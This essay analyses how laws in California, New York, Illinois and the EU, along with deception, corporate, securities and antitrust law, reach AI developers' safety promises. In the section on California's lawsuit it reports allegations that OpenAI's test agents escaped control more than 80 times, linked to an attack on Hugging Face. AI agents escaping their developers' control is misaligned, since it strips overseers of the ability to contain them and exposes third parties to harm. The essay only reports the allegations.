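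OpenAI replied that it had not needed the safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and interpreted it as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement.

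Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right as good practice, but SB 53 makes it hard to punish a company for ambiguous wording. The state would have to prove that the developer broke a rule whose meaning is in dispute, and the developer could defend its public statements about compliance as reasonable and made in good faith. A company's lawyers might well respond by making its next framework vaguer.

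The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no enforcement action over the model appears to have become public. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because companies need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, finds that the act shares its main features with SB 53. Developers must publish a safety protocol, assess and reduce their models' risks, and report incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later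 ones.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have made developers hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and then took it out. In both states, developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, as it could with the similar promise made at Seoul.

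Illinois went further with S.B. 315, which makes outside audits compulsory from 2028. Unlike OpenAI's pilot, these audits aren't voluntary, so a developer can't decline one because it dislikes the auditor's questions. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

Under two California laws of September 2026, people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law must register from 2029, and may not take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that developers don't have to get an audit, but that having one can help reduce their liability for harm. If Anthropic wanted Accenture to do such an audit, the state might have to decide whether their existing contract would reasonably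 be expected to impair Accenture's objectivity.

The federal government opposes all of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override them. A developer planning for 2028 therefore can't be sure that the Illinois audits will be required.

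The European Union's AI Act carries much larger penalties. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by adversarial testing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

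Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter contains a firmer version of the promise to withhold unsafe models, because signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its serious risks to be acceptable. They still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission, which can challenge their reasoning.

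CSIS notes that the AI Act does not require outside evaluation. The Code requires signatories to appoint qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searches early and cannot find anyone suitable. Civil society has a weaker position, because the Code lists interviews, surveys and "community consultations" only among the options for gathering information about a model's risks. Civil society organisations took part in drafting the Code, which gave them more influence over its rules than they have over any particular model.

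### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry. It has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Consumers cannot sue under the law that gives the FTC this power.

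Legal enforcement works best for statements about the present. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model and they don't, the statement is false when someone reads it. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because a company can make it honestly and later change its mind. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause training, and a customer who read the announcement would have trouble claiming to have been misled about the policy after that date.

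The FTC generally responds to a company's first deception by obtaining an order telling it to stop, and can seek civil fines if the company violates that order. Facebook settled with the agency over broken privacy promises in 2012, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A developer might therefore pay little in fines for its first broken safety promise, but it would risk much larger fines if it broke another while under an order.

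The FTC is conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A senior official confirmed it on 30 September 2026 and said it concerns the potential dangers of their technology to consumers, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The inquiry covers more than broken promises, and it does not mean the FTC has accused any company of wrongdoing. The official spoke a day after six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

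State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, but not SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, Bonta can argue that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, and he does not have to find a customer who relied on them. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as safety.

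Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major developer had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

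That reply could help OpenAI on the nuisance claim, where a court may ask what a reasonable developer would have done. It is weaker against the deception claim, because it does not show that OpenAI's public statements about its own testing were true.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The unfair competition law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court has some freedom in deciding what counts as one violation. If it found 100,000 violations, for example, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

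The case has already produced one disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta had been using subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, and he complains that OpenAI answered mainly with public material and redacted messages. Even so, a prosecutor with subpoena power obtained a figure that would have been very useful in OpenAI's own reports, although the number alone doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

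Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. He alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The suit has ten counts, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. Naming Altman may make breaking a promise less attractive, since a chief executive might accept a fine for the company more readily than one for himself.

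No court has yet decided either case. The states' allegations show what prosecutors think deception law covers, but judges may disagree, particularly about whether general assurances of safety are specific enough to mislead anyone.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. When their directors balance profit against the company's stated public purpose, they must also consider the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Illustrators whose work trains a model could plausibly claim to be among them. But Delaware law gives neither illustrators nor the public a right to sue over how directors strike that balance.

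Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million. In a private company worth $1 trillion, they would need shares worth $20 billion. If that company went public, a medium-sized pension fund could sue by itself, including one that belongs to an actors' or journalists' union.

The law protects directors who put safety before profit much more reliably than it forces them to do so. A lawsuit challenging the directors' decision would be difficult to win, because the decision stands if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board that discussed a dangerous model, read the test results and released it anyway would have a good chance of meeting that standard.

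### Anthropic's trust and share offering

Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Under its filing, the seven co-founders would vote together through a new company holding 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders could therefore outvote all other investors on those matters.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to balance this power. The Straits Times, working from a draft of the filing, reported in September that the trust would elect four of the seven directors. But according to a later Associated Press article, published by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors, and the founders and other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, whose vote could break a tie, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably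 control.

The founders could thus block a seventh director but couldn't impose their own choice. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board. If the trustees objected to a release, their main recourse would be to replace directors, which is slow, and the model might be on sale long before they finished.

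The filing itself creates a different kind of liability. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contains a materially false statement, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. For example, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could direct computing power to its research and safety priorities. If internal records showed that it had instead failed to build a good one, investors who lost money because of the false explanation might have a claim.

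The company's broader pledge to pursue the long-term benefit of humanity carries much less legal risk, because investors could not easily prove it false. Google included the words "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but they were not legally binding.

Anthropic also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". This helps protect it from lawsuits by shareholders who lose money when it delays a model for safety reasons, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying anything. Securities law compensates investors for losses on their shares, so someone harmed by an unsafe model would get nothing from such a lawsuit unless they also owned stock.

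### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, which gives two attorneys general additional power over it. Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both supervise how charities use their assets. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it could proceed only if neither state objected. In a letter that September, quoted by MLex (2025), attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this.

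They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial return.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit foundation, and it can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release.
- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
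- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

The first condition is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, under which directors may weigh profit against safety. The second gives a specific committee the power to stop a release, which none of the joint commitments of 2023 and 2024 did. But the committee is not required to use that power at any stated level of risk. The conditions also bind only OpenAI. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to bargain with it.

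### An antitrust suit against slowing down together

The law can also make a safety promise harder to keep. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to coordinate the pace of their work. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

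Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to competitors using collective restraint as a "shortcut", but not to one company slowing down by itself. The suit therefore probably does not threaten the Seoul promise, in which each company withholds its own unsafe models according to its own thresholds. It does threaten agreements to pause together, which developers often propose when they explain why they cannot pause alone.

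To win, the plaintiffs must prove that an agreement existed and that it unreasonably restrained competition. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement by senior staff at several developers about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything, so the evidence of an agreement may be the weakest part of the case. Federal law would triple any damages the plaintiffs won.

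The companies would have more trouble arguing that safety justifies an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. AI developers could reply that a short delay to fix a known fault is quite different from a ban on price competition, but they would be taking a considerable risk.

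Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. They may both be right, because the antitrust risk depends on the kind of cooperation. It is small when two companies warn each other about a new jailbreak and large when they agree on a release date.

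Around the time OpenAI launched Astra, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined state legislators from New York and Illinois in asking developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, according to a California State Senate press release. If a company had done so, its cooperation could have been cited in the lawsuit, because a letter from state legislators does not give a company immunity from federal antitrust law.

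### Which promises the law reaches

The legal routes cover the three promises very unevenly.

| Route | Sharing risk research | Withholding unsafe models | Consulting outsiders before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public framework and a report with each new model; some reports go only to the state | Only as far as the developer's own framework requires it | Developer discloses its use of outside evaluators, but need not use any |
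| RAISE Act | Public safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours | Developer must reduce risks under its own protocol | As in SB 53 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Public safety framework | Developer must reduce risks under its own framework | Outside evaluation is compulsory |
| EU AI Act and Code | Detailed reports to the Commission | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Code requires outside evaluators in most cases; community consultation is optional |
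| Deception law | Covers misleading statements and some omissions | Covers a false claim to have withheld or tested a model | Covers a false claim to have consulted people, if it matters to customers |
| Public benefit law | No specific duty | Shareholders can challenge a release, with poor odds | Directors must weigh affected people's interests, but need not ask them |
| Conditions on OpenAI | Notice to two attorneys general about governance | A committee can halt a release | No specific duty |
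| Share-offering law | Covers false statements that matter to investors | Same | Same |

The promise to share risk research has the firmest legal support, because a court can easily tell whether a company published a required document. The promise to withhold unsafe models is enforceable mostly on terms that developers write themselves, except in the EU and, to some extent, at OpenAI.

None of these duties requires a developer to consult creators or journalists before releasing a product. Where the laws require developers to involve outsiders, those outsiders must be qualified to evaluate a model for catastrophic or other serious risks. Novelists and newspaper editors would rarely qualify, and the harms they fear mostly fall outside the American definitions of catastrophe.

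European creators are in a somewhat better position after release. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Code's copyright chapter also requires them to give rights holders a way to complain. An illustrator could learn from the summary that a company had collected images from a site where she sells her work, and then object, but the company would already have trained the model.

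Deception law might help if a developer lied about consultation. Suppose a company advertised a music generator as "designed with working musicians" when it had only shown a few of them the finished product. A regulator could argue that this misled customers who cared how the company had treated artists. But the company could avoid the problem by removing the slogan, without giving musicians any say in the design.

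The main way creators can currently get an enforceable right to be consulted is to negotiate for one. Disney could have written such a right into its licence for Sora, and a union could ask for one before its members let a developer record their voices. The contract could specify when consultation must begin, what the union may see and what it may publish, and the union could go to court if the developer launched the product without consulting it.
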